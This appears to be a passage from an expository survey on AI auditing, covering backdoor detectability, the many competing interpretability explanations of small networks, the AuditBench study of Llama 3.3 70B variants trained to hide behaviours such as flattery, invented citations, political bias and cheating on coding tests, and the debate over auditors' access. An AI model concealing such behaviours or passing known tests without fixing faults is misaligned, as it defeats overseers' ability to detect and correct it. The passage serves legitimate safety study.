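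The last question in the table is hard for a different reason. A network with fixed weights multiplies each unknown input by a known number, but when a fault can change the weights, they become unknowns too, and the unknowns multiply each other. For example, in a chain of two units that only multiply, the output for an input of 1 is the product of the two weights. If each weight can be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1, the output ranges from 0.81 to 1.21. This range is easy to calculate, but larger networks can combine many such products into arbitrary systems of polynomial equations. The question is therefore hard even for networks with no ReLU units, for which the usual verification problems are easy.

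These are worst-case results, and Wurm notes that a problem in any of these classes can still have easy instances. The results also do not settle whether backdoors are detectable in practice. The undetectable backdoors described earlier depend on cryptographic assumptions and on one particular way of planting them. Wurm's theorem requires no cryptographic assumptions, but it doesn't show that any particular backdoor is hard to find.

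Verification also requires a precise statement of the property to be checked. Limits on a number are easy to write as inequalities, but nobody has a formula for whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

### Many explanations of one network

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to find the algorithm that a network's weights carry out. But several incompatible algorithms may seem to describe the same fixed weights equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025) tested whether this happens in networks small enough for them to list the candidate explanations.

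Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is the parity of two bits, so four queries cover every possible input. Many combinations of simpler gates compute it. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse.

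Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies. The first looks for a *circuit*, here meaning a part of the network that computes the function on its own, and then interprets it. They removed everything outside each candidate circuit and checked whether what remained still computed XOR. They found 85 that did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates that matched their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

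The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. To test for a match, researchers replace an intermediate value in the algorithm with the value it would have for a different input, and make the corresponding change to the neurons. If the algorithm is in the network, the outputs of the two should still match. Méloux and colleagues tested two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons.

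Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median from 38 to 910,000 under the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 under the second. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one match under the second. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, though the decline stopped at about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

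Some of this variety may reflect redundancy. A table with six legs can stand on many different sets of three, and finding several of these sets doesn't make it unclear how the table stands. But redundancy can't explain the hundreds of conflicting labellings within a single circuit.

Stricter criteria might reduce the number of explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. They also discuss combining several kinds of test. In their experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

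Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. An engineer may not care that there are two explanations if both correctly predict what the network does and how to change it. The ambiguity is then harmless in the sense described earlier. If the two explanations predict different results from removing a neuron, an engineer with access to the weights can remove it and see what happens.

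Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models are very different from their toy networks, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. Until someone does, an auditor who finds one convincing explanation of a model can't assume it rules out the others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on interpretability for safety.

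### Searching for hidden behaviours

Access to a model's internals can help auditors find what they are looking for, even if they can't fully explain the model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps in *AuditBench*. They prepared 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely disclosed when asked. For example, some versions flatter every user, and others invent citations about AI safety or subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

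The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model under audit, set that model's system prompt and, in most tests, use one additional tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each tool, or 896 per tool.

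| Access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many automatically written openings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus adjusting the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

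The first four rows use only inputs and outputs. The last row shows the weakest of five white-box tools, all of which did worse than the best black-box tools. How much the white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had created the models. On the group of models that was easiest to audit, the white-box tools averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone and 86.6 per cent for the best black-box tool. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

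The internals still contain at least as much information as the outputs, because anyone with the weights can run the model and carry out every black-box test. But the agent had only one extra tool at a time, and it often used that tool badly. For example, one white-box tool detected internal features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent usually failed to draw the right conclusion. The "honest" models also often produced false confessions, which misled the agent. A more capable agent might close some of the gap.

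The high success rate of the black-box tools doesn't contradict the theoretical limits either. Those limits apply to functions that behave identically outside a rare trigger set, and many of AuditBench's behaviours appear in ordinary replies. Even when a behaviour had a trigger, the models' outputs revealed it. One such behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely revealed it, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the agent had these models write the user's messages, they invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to the right answer in 15 of 16 audits for one group of models and 14 of 16 for another.

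An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has one of these behaviours, and uses the tool that succeeds 58 per cent of the time. Even if the tool never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would lower that chance only to about 30 per cent. AuditBench can't be used to measure how common false alarms are, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour.

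Its white-box tools examined only the altered model, and comparing that model with the original might work better. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after further training, and identified the subject of that training more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. They also warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually.

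### How much access should auditors have?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need to see more than outputs. A model has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors who can only query a system also can't separate the model from any filters around it, so they may credit the model with refusals that come from a filter.

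With the weights, auditors can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, which lets them search for failures much more efficiently. They can also train the model further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally display. AuditBench tested neither method, so its results aren't evidence against them.

Casper and colleagues also call for *outside-the-box* access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. This can be more useful than the weights. The AuditBench agent had to guess each hidden behaviour, but anyone who read the data used to implant it would have found it described or demonstrated there.

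Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest an arrangement in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but not copy its weights. Auditors could also work in secure facilities or under legal agreements.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) calls black-box access the minimum that every auditor should have and lists several advantages. Behavior seen in a system's outputs is definitely something the system does, whereas evidence from its code or training data is less conclusive. An auditor can repeat the same test after a company changes its model's design, and can use it to compare models that work in completely different ways. Black-box tests also cost less and don't expose trade secrets.

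The two positions are closer than the titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't reveal what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. Casper and colleagues don't propose giving up queries. The two groups disagree mainly about how much access beyond queries a typical audit should have, since Cen and Alur think that access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

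Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test, in which the starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose a rule allows a model to give harmful answers to at most 1 per cent of some set of prompts. If the law presumes that the model complies, an untested model is treated as compliant. If the law presumes that it doesn't, the company has to provide the evidence, and 299 random prompts without a harmful answer would be enough at the usual 5 per cent level. If the rule allowed no harmful answers, no random sample would be enough, and the company would need evidence from inside the model or from how it was built.
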